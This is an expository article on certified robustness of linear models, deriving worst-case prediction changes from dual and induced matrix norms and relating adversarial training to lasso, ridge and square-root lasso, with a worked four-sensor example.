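# Robustness certificates for linear models and the matrix norms behind them

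## What a robustness certificate for a linear model promises

A linear model computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Least-squares regression and many forecasting methods produce models of this kind, and the last layer of most neural networks has the same form. A robustness certificate for a linear model is a proven upper bound on how far the outputs can move when the input changes by at most a given amount. The bound follows from the weights alone and is exact in many cases, whereas proofs for deep networks take a lot of computation and often give loose bounds.

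### The model and the altered input

A linear model has the form f(x) = Wx + b. The input x is a list of d numerical features, W is an m × d matrix of weights with one row for each output, and b is a list of m constants. (Strictly, a nonzero b makes the model affine, but b will cancel shortly.) W and b are fixed after training. At test time, the model receives x + δ instead of x. The perturbation δ may come from an attacker or a badly calibrated sensor. The certificate requires no assumption about δ except that its size is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

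Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017), in *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, studied this setting in financial forecasting, where an attacker alters the future inputs of a fixed forecaster to push the forecast in the attacker's favour. They tested linear forecasters on ten real futures markets, and the best defence cut the forecaster's loss by 78 to 97%. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls it poisoning and distinguishes it from evasion, which happens at deployment. *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (2022) offers certificates against altered training labels.

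The running example is a model with four features, two outputs, b = 0 and these weights:

```
W =   1   1   1   1
      3   0   0   0
```

For example, a linear model could have four sensor readings as inputs and two outputs. The first output is the sum of the readings, and the second is three times the reading of sensor one.

### Three ways to measure a budget

A norm assigns a size to a list of numbers. The ℓp norm raises the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. As p grows, the largest absolute value dominates the sum, and the limit, the ℓ∞ norm, equals that value. Robustness work mostly uses p = 1, 2 and ∞.

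| Norm | Size of δ | What a budget permits | Size of δ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute entries | a few features changed a lot, or many changed a little | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares | any pattern of change with limited total energy | 0.2 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute entry | every feature changed slightly, all at once | 0.1 |

A budget of 0.1 is therefore meaningless without a norm, and the largest possible difference between norms grows with the number of features. With 10,000 features, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows a perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is 10 and whose ℓ1 norm is 1,000. However, any δ within an ℓ1 budget of ε is also within the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets of the same ε.

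The right norm depends on where the perturbation comes from. An ℓ∞ budget suits a set of instruments that each have a stated tolerance, because all of them may err at once. An ℓ2 budget suits noise of limited total power. An ℓ1 budget suits an attacker who can make only a limited total absolute change, however it is spread across the inputs. The fit is rougher for images, and according to the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), neither ℓ2 nor ℓ∞ is a perfect model of human perception. A norm still defines an explicit set of perturbations about which one can prove something.

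An ℓ1 budget allows a few large changes but does not force them, although people often describe it as the budget for such changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran three ℓ1 attacks against image classifiers and capped the change to any single coordinate. In each of 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, some cap of at most 32/255 of the pixel range preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success. At the caps they selected, the median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest single change fell by 80%. These networks had ordinary training; results varied more for networks trained to resist attacks. Against a linear model with one output, an attacker with an ℓ1 budget can never do better than to use all of it on the feature with the largest weight.

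### Why one number covers every input

Subtract the clean prediction from the perturbed one:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = (W(x + δ) + b) − (Wx + b) = Wδ.

The prediction change Wδ does not depend on x or b. If a certain δ raises the sum of the sensor readings by 0.4 at one input, it raises the sum by 0.4 at every input. So a user can bound Wδ once, before any input arrives, and the bound will hold even for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

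Nonlinear models lack this property. A certificate for a network normally holds at only one input, and Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) stress in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that it is only a local guarantee. For example, the method of Zhang and Frank (2026) in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* estimates the variance and slope of a network's output under random noise around a given input, so each new input needs new estimates.

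### Singular values and rank

Wδ is the same for every x but depends heavily on the direction of δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the perturbation (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) changes the two outputs of the running example by 0.4 and 0.3. The perturbation (0, 0.1, −0.1, 0) changes neither, because the changes to the second and third sensors cancel in the sum and the second output does not depend on either sensor.

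Singular values describe this dependence. With two features, the perturbations of ℓ2 size 1 form a circle, and a matrix with two outputs turns the circle into an ellipse. The half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the singular values. In the running example, the perturbations of ℓ2 size 1 form a sphere in four dimensions, and W maps it onto a filled ellipse in the plane of the two outputs, with half-axes σ1 = 3.226 and σ2 = 1.611.

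The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (4, 3) and (3, 9). These eigenvalues solve λ² − 13λ + 27 = 0, so they are 10.405 and 2.595. The input direction for σ1 is roughly (0.97, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13), almost entirely along sensor one, which feeds both outputs. The direction for σ2 is roughly (−0.23, 0.56, 0.56, 0.56), perpendicular to the first. Because the input has four dimensions, there are two more perpendicular directions, for instance (0, 1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, −2), and W sends both to zero.

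The rank of W is the number of nonzero singular values, here two. It is also the dimension of the set of changes Wδ that the model can produce, but it doesn't measure how large those changes are. If the second row were (3, 3, 3, 3), the second output would always be three times the first, so the ellipse would collapse to a line segment and the rank would drop to one. Yet the remaining singular value would be 6.325, almost double the old σ1.

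### What makes a bound a certificate

A certificate for a classifier is usually defined strictly, as in *From Approximation to Emergence*, as a proof that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every perturbation δ within the budget, meaning that the predicted class does not change. A model with continuous outputs can rarely meet this definition, since almost any change to the input moves the output a little. Mangal and colleagues leave regression aside for the related reason that what counts as robust there depends on how the output will be used. A certificate for a linear model is therefore a computable bound on how far the output can move, with a proof that the bound holds for every perturbation within the budget.

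Such a bound is sound if no allowed perturbation changes the output by more than the bound, and tight if some allowed perturbation changes it by exactly that much. In the running example, the second output changes by exactly 3δ₁, where δ₁ is the change to sensor one. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the change is at most 3ε, and the perturbation (ε, 0, 0, 0) reaches this limit, so the bound 3ε is both sound and tight. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a looser bound, equal to the ℓ2 size of the weights times the largest allowed ℓ2 size of δ. The weights (3, 0, 0, 0) have ℓ2 size 3, and δ can have ℓ2 size up to 2ε within the ℓ∞ budget. The resulting bound of 6ε is sound but twice the true worst case.

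The slack matters when the user compares the bound with a tolerance. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the user can tolerate a change of 0.4. The model should pass, because its worst change is 0.3, but the loose bound of 0.6 fails the test. Mangal and colleagues make the same distinction between complete and incomplete certifiers, the programs that approve or refuse a model at an input. A complete certifier refuses only when it has found a perturbation that breaks the model, while an incomplete one may refuse because it failed to find a proof. Complete certification of deep networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it. For a linear model, a tight bound is enough for completeness, because if the bound exceeds the tolerance, some allowed perturbation changes the output by more than the tolerance.

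A sound certificate gives an upper bound on the worst-case change, while attacks give a lower bound. If someone tries a thousand perturbations and records the largest change, the worst case is at least that large, and another attempt may raise this bound. When an attack reaches the certified number, that number is the exact worst case.

### Change, error and radius

Three different guarantees go by the name of robustness certificate, and much confusion comes from reading one of them as another.

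A bound on the prediction change limits the size of Wδ, the difference between the model's outputs before and after the perturbation δ. The bound does not depend on the correct answer, so a model whose weights are all zero has a perfect certificate of this kind even though its predictions may be wrong on every input.

A bound on the prediction error limits f(x + δ) − y, where y is the true target. This error is the residual, f(x) − y, plus the change Wδ. When the model has one output, the worst error is the absolute residual plus the largest possible change, because −δ is allowed whenever δ is, so an attacker can always push the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that the worst squared error is (|residual| + budget × norm of the weights)², where the norm that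 limits δ determines which norm applies to the weights. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, restate the identity as an average over training samples, where the targets are known. At deployment the target is usually unknown, so nobody can compute the bound.

The worst-case change also adds to the residual before the error is squared. For the first output of the running example, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and a residual of 0.5, the change is at most 0.4, so the error can reach 0.9 and the squared error 0.81. The sum of the separate squares is only 0.41. Ribeiro and Schön show that, on average over inputs, the worst-case squared error is always between one and two times that sum. In this example, it is about 1.98 times the sum.

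With several outputs, the residual and the largest change may point in different directions. In the running example, with the ℓ∞ budget still 0.1 and errors measured in the ℓ2 norm, the largest change is (0.4, 0.3), of size 0.5. If the residual is (0.3, −0.4), also of size 0.5, adding the sizes gives a bound of 1.0 on the error, but no allowed perturbation pushes it above 0.86. So the sum of the two sizes, which is the exact worst-case error for one output, is in general only a valid upper bound for several.

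A certified radius is the largest budget that keeps the change in the output within a tolerance τ chosen by the user. Zhang and Frank define it this way for regression (they write ε for the tolerance) and measure the change from the model's own prediction, because the true value may not be available at test time. For a linear model, if a unit of budget can change the output by at most K, the radius is τ/K. The sum of the four sensor readings has K = 4 under an ℓ∞ budget, so a tolerance of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.05. Under an ℓ2 budget, K is 2 and the radius is 0.1. The larger radius doesn't mean the model is more robust, because the two budgets are measured in different norms.

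In classification, only the sign of the score matters, so the tolerance is the margin, the score's distance from zero. The radius therefore depends on the input x. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, derive exact radii for linear classifiers by dividing the margin at x by a norm of the weights. That norm is the same for every input, so if the score is the sum of the readings, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.2 where the sum is 0.8 and 0.02 where it is 0.08.

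### Which norm of W?

All three guarantees depend on the largest change that a unit of budget can cause, and the choice of norm can alter that quantity enormously. Ribeiro and Schön give a case with m features, each weakly related to the target. The best predictor gives every feature the weight 1/√m, and its mean squared error on clean inputs is 1/m, which approaches zero as m grows. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, its prediction changes by at most ε, however many features there are. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the change can reach √m·ε, which grows without limit. Part of that growth comes from the construction, because a typical feature shrinks like 1/√m and a fixed ℓ∞ budget eventually exceeds the size of the features. But the changes allowed by the two budgets would diverge for this predictor at any scale, because the ℓ2 budget's effect depends on the ℓ2 norm of the weights and the ℓ∞ budget's effect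 depends on their ℓ1 norm.

When a model has several outputs, the user also has to choose a norm for the error. The change (0.4, 0.3) has size 0.4 if the user cares about the worst single output, 0.5 in ℓ2, and 0.7 if the errors add up. Each pair of budget norm and error norm has its own measure of W, called an induced norm, which determines the bound. The problem is to identify that norm for a given pair.

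## The dual norm and the exact worst case for one output

For a model with one output, W has a single row w, and the prediction change is w·δ, the sum of each feature's weight times its change. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size 1. It depends on the norm used to measure δ, so it changes with the kind of budget.

The certificate follows directly from this definition. Take any nonzero δ of size at most ε and divide it by its size ‖δ‖. The result u has size 1, so w·u ≤ ‖w‖∗, and therefore w·δ = ‖δ‖(w·u) ≤ ε‖w‖∗. The perturbation −δ has the same size, so −(w·δ) obeys the same limit, and

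|w·δ| ≤ ε‖w‖∗.

The bound is also tight, because some u of size 1 attains the maximum in the definition, and εu is an allowed perturbation that changes the prediction by exactly ε‖w‖∗. For the three usual budgets, computing both u and the norm takes one pass over the weights.

### The worst perturbation for each budget

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each feature may change independently by up to ε, so no term wᵢδᵢ can exceed ε|wᵢ|. An attacker reaches that limit in every term by raising each feature with a positive weight and lowering each one with a negative weight by ε. The total is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm.

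An ℓ1 budget of ε limits the sum of the absolute changes to the features to ε. A unit of change to feature i moves the prediction by |wᵢ|, so no allowed perturbation can move it by more than ε times the largest absolute weight. Putting the entire change on a feature with that weight reaches the limit. The dual of the ℓ1 norm is therefore the ℓ∞ norm.

The product w·δ equals ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between w and δ. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, it is largest when δ has length ε and points the same way as w, which gives δ = εw/‖w‖₂. Each feature then changes in proportion to its weight. The prediction changes by ε‖w‖₂, so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

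These are cases of Hölder's inequality, by which the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the worst perturbation changes feature i by ε(|wᵢ|/N)^(q−1), with the sign of wᵢ, where N is the ℓq norm of w. As p grows, the exponent q − 1 tends to zero, and the changes to all features with nonzero weight approach the same size. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows and the change concentrates on the features with the largest weights.

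We can treat the two rows of the running example as separate models, a sum model with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and a single-sensor model with weights (3, 0, 0, 0). Their worst cases for ε = 0.1 are as follows.

| Budget | Dual norm, sum model | A worst δ for the sum model | Largest change, sum model | Dual norm, single-sensor model | Largest change, single-sensor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
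| ℓ2 | 2 | (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| ℓ∞ | 4 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 | 3 | 0.3 |

The perturbation (0.1, 0, 0, 0) is a worst case for the single-sensor model under all three budgets. The sum model has many worst cases under the ℓ1 budget because its weights are equal. For example, changing each sensor by 0.025 shifts the output as much as changing one sensor by 0.1.

### From the change to the error

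Write r for the residual, so that the error after the perturbation is r + w·δ. Then

|r + w·δ| ≤ |r| + |w·δ| ≤ |r| + ε‖w‖∗.

The second inequality is the certificate, which is tight. The first is the triangle inequality, which can lose something when there are several outputs. With one output it loses nothing, because r and w·δ are single numbers and the attacker can match the sign of r by choosing between εu and −εu. Both inequalities then hold with equality, which proves the formula of Ribeiro and Schön for the worst-case squared error:

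(|r| + ε‖w‖∗)².

The same argument covers other losses. Under the allowed perturbations, the prediction ranges over exactly the interval [f(x) − ε‖w‖∗, f(x) + ε‖w‖∗]. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove that for any convex loss the worst case is at one of the two ends, so two evaluations are enough to find it. The end nearer the target can have the larger loss. Suppose the loss is 10 per unit of underprediction and 1 per unit of overprediction, and the model overpredicts by 0.1. If the prediction can move by 0.2 either way, the loss is 0.3 at the upper end and 1.0 at the lower end.

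With a residual of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the two models have these worst-case absolute errors:

| Budget | Sum model | Single-sensor model |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| ℓ2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The sum model is safer than the single-sensor model under an ℓ2 budget but less safe under ℓ∞. The sum model depends a little on every sensor, which is a problem only if all four can be wrong together, while the single-sensor model ignores three of them and depends heavily on the fourth. Under a general ℓp budget, the dual norm of (1, 1, 1, 1) is 4^(1/q), which passes 3 at p ≈ 4.8, so the ranking flips there.

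Averaged over many inputs, the worst-case squared error is the mean of r², plus 2ε‖w‖∗ times the mean of |r|, plus ε²‖w‖∗². If the residuals follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the mean of |r| is about 0.80 times their root mean square, so the average depends only on that root mean square and ε‖w‖∗. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) uses this closed form for ℓ2 budgets to analyse how the weights evolve when stochastic gradient descent minimises the worst-case loss. For the sum model with residuals of root mean square 0.5, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.45, slightly below the 0.49 for a model whose residual is always 0.5.

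### Training on the worst-case loss

The certificate ε‖w‖∗ holds for any weights, however they were chosen. Adversarial training chooses them with the attack in mind: it minimises the average worst-case loss over the training samples, as if an attacker had altered each input within the budget. For a neural network this requires a search for a bad perturbation at every step. For linear regression with one output, the exact formula replaces the search, and the loss over n samples is

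(1/n) Σ (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖∗)² = mean of rᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖∗ × mean of |rᵢ| + ε²‖w‖∗².

This function of w is convex, so a standard solver can find its global minimum. It is also ordinary squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, and statisticians have used such penalties for decades. Ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂² to the mean squared error, and the lasso adds λ‖w‖₁, which sets some weights to exactly zero. An ℓ2 budget penalises the ℓ2 norm, as ridge does, and an ℓ∞ budget penalises the ℓ1 norm, as the lasso does. (With several outputs, the penalty involves norms of a whole matrix.)

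The middle term is where the methods differ. Ridge and the lasso have a penalty strength λ that the user fixes in advance, while here the strength depends on the mean of |rᵢ|, which changes with w. Ribeiro and colleagues give conditions under which the difference disappears. The model has no constant b, every feature averages zero over the training data, every target is positive, and the weights are small enough that no prediction is larger in absolute value than its target. (It suffices that ‖w‖∗ is at most the smallest ratio of target to input size, yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖.) Then no prediction exceeds its target, so the mean of |rᵢ| is the mean target minus the mean prediction, and the mean prediction is zero. The loss becomes, up to a constant,

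mean of rᵢ² + (ε‖w‖∗ + mean of yᵢ)².

Minimising the worst-case loss under an ℓ∞ budget ε gives a lasso solution for some λ, but no closed formula converts ε into λ. Similar reasoning connects an ℓ2 budget to ridge.

These conditions are so narrow that even a freely fitted constant b would break them, since raising b would shrink every residual until one changed sign. But Ribeiro and colleagues show that the similarity holds approximately for large samples when the features have distributions symmetric about zero. In that case the signs of the residuals have almost no correlation with the features, which is what the argument depends on.

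Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, illustrate this with a diabetes dataset: 442 patients, ten variables (age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements), and a measure of disease progression a year later. They fitted the model at many values of ε and λ and plotted each coefficient against the ℓ1 norm of the coefficient vector. The curves for the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training are almost indistinguishable, even where the condition on the predictions fails. Ridge and ℓ2 adversarial training also look alike until the budget is large. Ridge coefficients decay gradually towards zero, whereas all ten coefficients of the ℓ2 adversarial fit collapse to zero at a budget of about 0.3. This is a comparison by eye on one small dataset, but it agrees with the theory both where the methods match and where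 they differ.

With the variable penalty, the user can also choose ε without knowing how large the noise is. The standard error guarantee for the lasso requires λ to grow with the noise in the targets, which the user rarely knows. The corresponding guarantee for ℓ∞ adversarial training requires ε > 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁, where the rows of X are the training inputs and e is the list of noise values. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required ε stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues used this bound to choose ε for genetic data from wheat, substituting random numbers for the unknown noise, and the resulting model did about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

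### Very small and very large budgets

If the training budget is large enough, the best model ignores its inputs. Near w = 0, raising the weights lowers the loss through the fit, in proportion to (Xᵀy)·w, and raises it through the penalty, in proportion to ε‖w‖∗‖y‖₁. The most that (Xᵀy)·w can reach per unit of ‖w‖∗ is ‖Xᵀy‖, because the dual of the dual norm is the original norm. So the zero model is optimal exactly when

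ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁,

with the norm in the numerator being the one that measures the budget. The lasso has a similar cutoff. Ridge has none, which accounts for the collapse in the diabetes data.

A model with more features than training samples can usually fit the data exactly in infinitely many ways. The minimum-norm interpolator is the exact fit with the smallest ‖w‖∗, and hence the smallest certificate. Ridge approaches the ℓ2 version of it as λ tends to zero but doesn't reach it for any positive λ. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training reaches it for every ε up to a positive threshold and for no larger ε. The threshold is 1/(n × the largest absolute entry of α), where n is the number of training samples and α is the vector of n numbers that maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1.

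An example small enough to solve by hand shows both cutoffs. It has two training samples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and targets 2 and 1, and an ℓ∞ budget ε. The only exact fit is w = (2, 1). Here α = (1, 1), so the interpolation threshold is 1/2, and for ε below it adversarial training returns the exact fit. Just above 1/2, the second weight is zero and the first is close to 1. The first weight then shrinks as ε grows, following (2 − 3ε)/((1 − ε)² + ε²), and reaches zero at the second cutoff, ε = 2/3.

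The lasso on the same data gives (2 − λ, 1 − λ) until the second weight reaches zero, and then (2 − λ, 0). It moves gradually through the points between (2, 1) and (1, 0), while adversarial training crosses all of them at the single value ε = 1/2, where every point on that segment is equally good. The two methods therefore trace identical paths when plotted against the size of the weights, but the adversarial training path has a jump when plotted against the budget. The near-identical diabetes curves used the size of the weights as the horizontal axis, so they could not have shown such a jump.

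Ribeiro and colleagues found the same abrupt transition at the predicted threshold in five settings, including synthetic data with 60 samples and 200 features. They also found that the best training budget under attack did not always equal the attack budget, so 0.1 may not be the best training budget against perturbations of size 0.1. For an interpolator trained with an ℓ2 budget and attacked under an ℓ∞ budget, their bound on the damage is looser by a factor of √d, because the ℓ1 norm of the weights can grow that much faster than the ℓ2 norm.

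### One budget per sample or one for the whole dataset

Adversarial training gives every sample its own budget of ε. An older line of work in robust optimisation puts a single budget on the whole matrix X, so an attacker can change some samples a lot if it changes the others very little. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) shows when training against such an attack is exactly equivalent to adding a penalty.

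Let r now be the list of all n residuals, let g be a norm on the residuals, and let h be a norm on the weights. The attacker adds a matrix Δ to X, and Δ is within the budget λ if g(Δv) ≤ λh(v) for every set of weights v. Their first theorem is that the largest value of g(r + Δw) is exactly g(r) + λh(w).

The triangle inequality gives g(r + Δw) ≤ g(r) + g(Δw), and the budget limits the last term to λh(w), so the worst case is at most g(r) + λh(w). To construct a Δ that reaches this bound, we use a list c of d numbers with c·w = h(w) and |c·v| ≤ h(v) for every v. Such a c exists because h is the dual of its own dual norm. If row i of Δ is c multiplied by λrᵢ/g(r), then Δw is r multiplied by λh(w)/g(r). It points in the same direction as r, so g(r + Δw) = g(r) + λh(w). This Δ is within the budget because g(Δv) = λ|c·v| ≤ λh(v) for every v. If all residuals are zero, any list u with g(u) = 1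 can replace r/g(r).

The worst attack changes every sample in the same pattern c, scaled by that sample's residual, so the samples that the model fits worst change the most. The triangle inequality is tight even though r has n entries, because a shared budget lets the attacker point Δw in any direction. If g is the ℓ2 norm and h is the ℓ1 norm, the budget limits each column of Δ, the changes to one feature across all samples, to an ℓ2 norm of λ. The robust problem is then the square-root lasso, which minimises ‖r‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁.

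With a separate budget for each sample, the attacker can't shift perturbation from one sample to another. Each prediction may change by up to ε‖w‖∗, and the worst attack changes every prediction by that amount, whatever the residuals are. Suppose two samples have residuals 0.5 and 0.1, and ε‖w‖∗ = 0.2. Separate budgets give errors of 0.7 and 0.3, with a root mean square of 0.539. If the attacker may instead choose any changes with a root mean square of 0.2, the most damaging are 0.277 and 0.055. The root mean square of the errors is then 0.561, which is the clean value of 0.361 plus 0.2, as the theorem states.

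So the equivalence with a fixed penalty can fail, and Bertsimas and Copenhaver determine exactly when. With a budget for each sample, the worst case equals the clean loss plus a penalty if the loss is the sum of the absolute errors or the largest absolute error. For every other ℓp loss, including the usual ℓ2, the clean loss plus the penalty is only an upper bound. If each entry of X may change by λ, which is an ℓ∞ budget for each sample, the worst ℓ2 loss lies between ‖r‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁ and ‖r‖₂ + √n·λ‖w‖₁. It reaches the upper value when all residuals have the same absolute size and approaches the lower one when a single residual is much larger than the rest. For a dataset the size of the diabetes study, √n is 21, so the strength of the equivalent penalty could vary by a factor of up to 21.

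This is consistent with the near-identical paths of the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training. Bertsimas and Copenhaver ask whether one fixed penalty reproduces the worst-case loss for all weights and residuals. Two losses that fail this test can still have the same minimiser once λ is tuned, as in the two-sample example above.

### A family that joins the two

In September 2026, Stefansson and colleagues placed the two kinds of budget in a single family. They start from distributionally robust regression, in which the attacker alters the distribution of the training data instead of individual samples. The Wasserstein distance measures the alteration by how much probability moves and how far. In the version of order k, moving a share s of the probability over a distance t adds s·tᵏ to a total, and the Wasserstein distance is the k-th root of the smallest possible total. The attacker may move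 inputs but not targets, and must keep the altered distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the original.

They prove that for every k from 2 to ∞ the worst-case loss equals the largest value of

(1/n) Σ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖∗)²

over all lists of nonnegative sample budgets t₁, …, tₙ whose k-th powers average at most εᵏ. This is the loss of adversarial training, except that the attacker also decides how to divide the budget among samples. At k = ∞ the constraint becomes tᵢ ≤ ε for each sample, which is ordinary adversarial training. At k = 2 only the root mean square of the budgets matters, and the loss becomes (root mean square of the residuals + ε‖w‖∗)². With an ℓ∞ norm on the inputs, its minimiser is the square-root lasso. For the two samples with residuals 0.5 and 0.1 and ε‖w‖∗ = 0.2, the family runs as follows:

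| Order k | Worst changes to the two predictions | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (square-root lasso) | 0.277 and 0.055 | 0.561 |
| 4 | 0.225 and 0.160 | 0.544 |
| ∞ (adversarial training) | 0.200 and 0.200 | 0.539 |

The worst-case loss is infinite for any nonzero weights when k < 2. An attacker can move a small share s of the probability a long distance t. The constraint on the attacker limits s·tᵏ, while the squared loss rises by roughly s·t²‖w‖∗². The attacker can therefore increase t and shrink s to keep s·tᵏ fixed, and the added loss grows without bound.

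Every model in the family has both cutoffs. The zero model is optimal when ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖/(n^(1/k)·‖y‖), where the norm of y is the dual of ℓk. For the data with targets 2 and 1, this cutoff falls from 0.667 at k = ∞ to 0.632 at k = 2. The interpolation threshold is the same for every k above 2 and usually higher at k = 2, so the square-root lasso (k = 2) usually fits the training data exactly over a wider range of ε.

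The choice of k appears to matter little for accuracy. Stefansson and colleagues prove that, for every k, the error on the training inputs, measured against the true linear relationship, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and as 1/n under stronger conditions on the data. For every k, a suitable ε does not depend on the noise level. Simulations with k = 2, 3, 6 and ∞ followed the predicted rates. The proven rates are upper bounds, so the methods could still differ substantially on some datasets.

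The choice of k matters more for what the training budget means. At k = ∞, ε limits the change to every sample. At k = 2, it limits only the root mean square of the changes, so a single sample may change by as much as √n·ε if the others stay fixed. The penalty of a square-root lasso is therefore not a tolerance for each input. The guarantee for an individual prediction is still ε‖w‖∗, computed from the fitted weights w with ε set to the budget expected at test time.

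## The induced matrix norm for several outputs

A model with m outputs responds to a perturbation δ with a list of m changes, Wδ. Suppose the budget limits the ℓp norm of δ and the user measures the change in the ℓq norm. The induced norm for this pair, or p→q norm, is

‖W‖p→q = the largest ‖Wu‖q over all u with ‖u‖p = 1.

The worst-case prediction change is exactly ε‖W‖p→q. The proof is the one for a single output, with ‖Wu‖q in place of w·u. For any nonzero δ within the budget, let u = δ/‖δ‖p. Then

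‖Wδ‖q = ‖δ‖p ‖Wu‖q ≤ ε‖W‖p→q,

so the bound is sound. It is also tight, because εu reaches it when u attains the maximum in the definition.

With one output, Wδ is the single number w·δ. Every ℓq norm of a single number is its absolute value, so the p→q norm is the dual norm ‖w‖∗ for every q.

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) applies the same quantity to the Jacobian of a neural network, the matrix of the network's slopes at a given input. For a linear model, this matrix is W. The paper describes the quantity as the largest gain in signal that a bounded input can cause.

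### The most sensitive combination of outputs

The dual norm is useful for several outputs too. Multiply each output by a weight and add the results. This gives a model with one output, whose weights are Wᵀa, where a is the list of m weights. Write p∗ for the exponent of the dual norm, so that 1/p + 1/p∗ = 1. The ℓq norm of any list z is the largest value of a·z over all a with ‖a‖q∗ = 1, because the dual of the dual norm is the original norm. Therefore

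‖W‖p→q = the largest ‖Wᵀa‖p∗ over all a with ‖a‖q∗ = 1.

*What Is a Matrix Norm?* (2021) proves this as an identity between a norm of W and a norm of its transpose. The identity means that the p→q norm is the dual norm of the most sensitive combination of outputs, where q determines which combinations are allowed.

### Nine norms for one model

For the running example, with rows (1,1,1,1) and (3,0,0,0), the usual three choices of p and q give these values of ‖W‖p→q:

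| Budget on δ | Change in ℓ1 (sum over outputs) | Change in ℓ2 | Change in ℓ∞ (worst output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 3.162 | 3 |
| ℓ2 | 4.359 | 3.226 | 3 |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 5 | 4 |

In the ℓ∞ column, only the largest output change counts, so each entry is the larger of the two outputs' dual norms. These norms are 1 and 3 under an ℓ1 budget, 2 and 3 under ℓ2, and 4 and 3 under ℓ∞.

In the ℓ1 column, the absolute changes add up, so the combinations to check have weights of +1 or −1. With two outputs there are only two, apart from an overall sign. The sum of the outputs has weights (4, 1, 1, 1), and the difference has weights (−2, 1, 1, 1). The sum is more sensitive under every budget. Its dual norms are 4 (the largest weight), √19 ≈ 4.359 (the ℓ2 norm) and 7 (the total of the weights).

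The ℓ2 column needs a separate argument for each budget. Under an ℓ1 budget, a unit change to one sensor moves the outputs by that sensor's column of W, and a change spread over several sensors moves them by a weighted average of columns, with some signs possibly reversed. This average can't be longer than the longest column, which is sensor one's (1, 3), with length √10 ≈ 3.162. Under an ℓ2 budget, the entry is the largest singular value, 3.226. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the allowed perturbations form a cube whose corners change each sensor by +1 or −1. Every point in the cube is a weighted average of the corners, so some corner gives the largest change. Raising all four sensors moves the outputs by (4, 3), which has length 5, and no other corner moves either output further.

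The worst perturbation can depend on the error norm as well as the budget. Under an ℓ2 budget of 1, an attacker who wants to move a single output as far as possible changes only sensor one. The perturbation that maximizes the ℓ2 size of the change is roughly (0.97, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13), and the one that maximizes the sum of the changes is roughly (0.92, 0.23, 0.23, 0.23). The other three sensors affect only the output that sums the readings, and changing them helps the attacker more when a change in that output adds directly to the total error. Under the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets, one perturbation is the worst for all three error norms.

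This model has nine correct sensitivities, one for each pair of norms, so a certificate is meaningless unless it names both norms. With ε = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.45, the model passes for seven of the pairs and fails for ∞→1 and ∞→2. Equal entries can describe different risks. The 1→1 norm is 4 because sensor one feeds both outputs, and the ∞→∞ norm is 4 because four small changes add up in one output.

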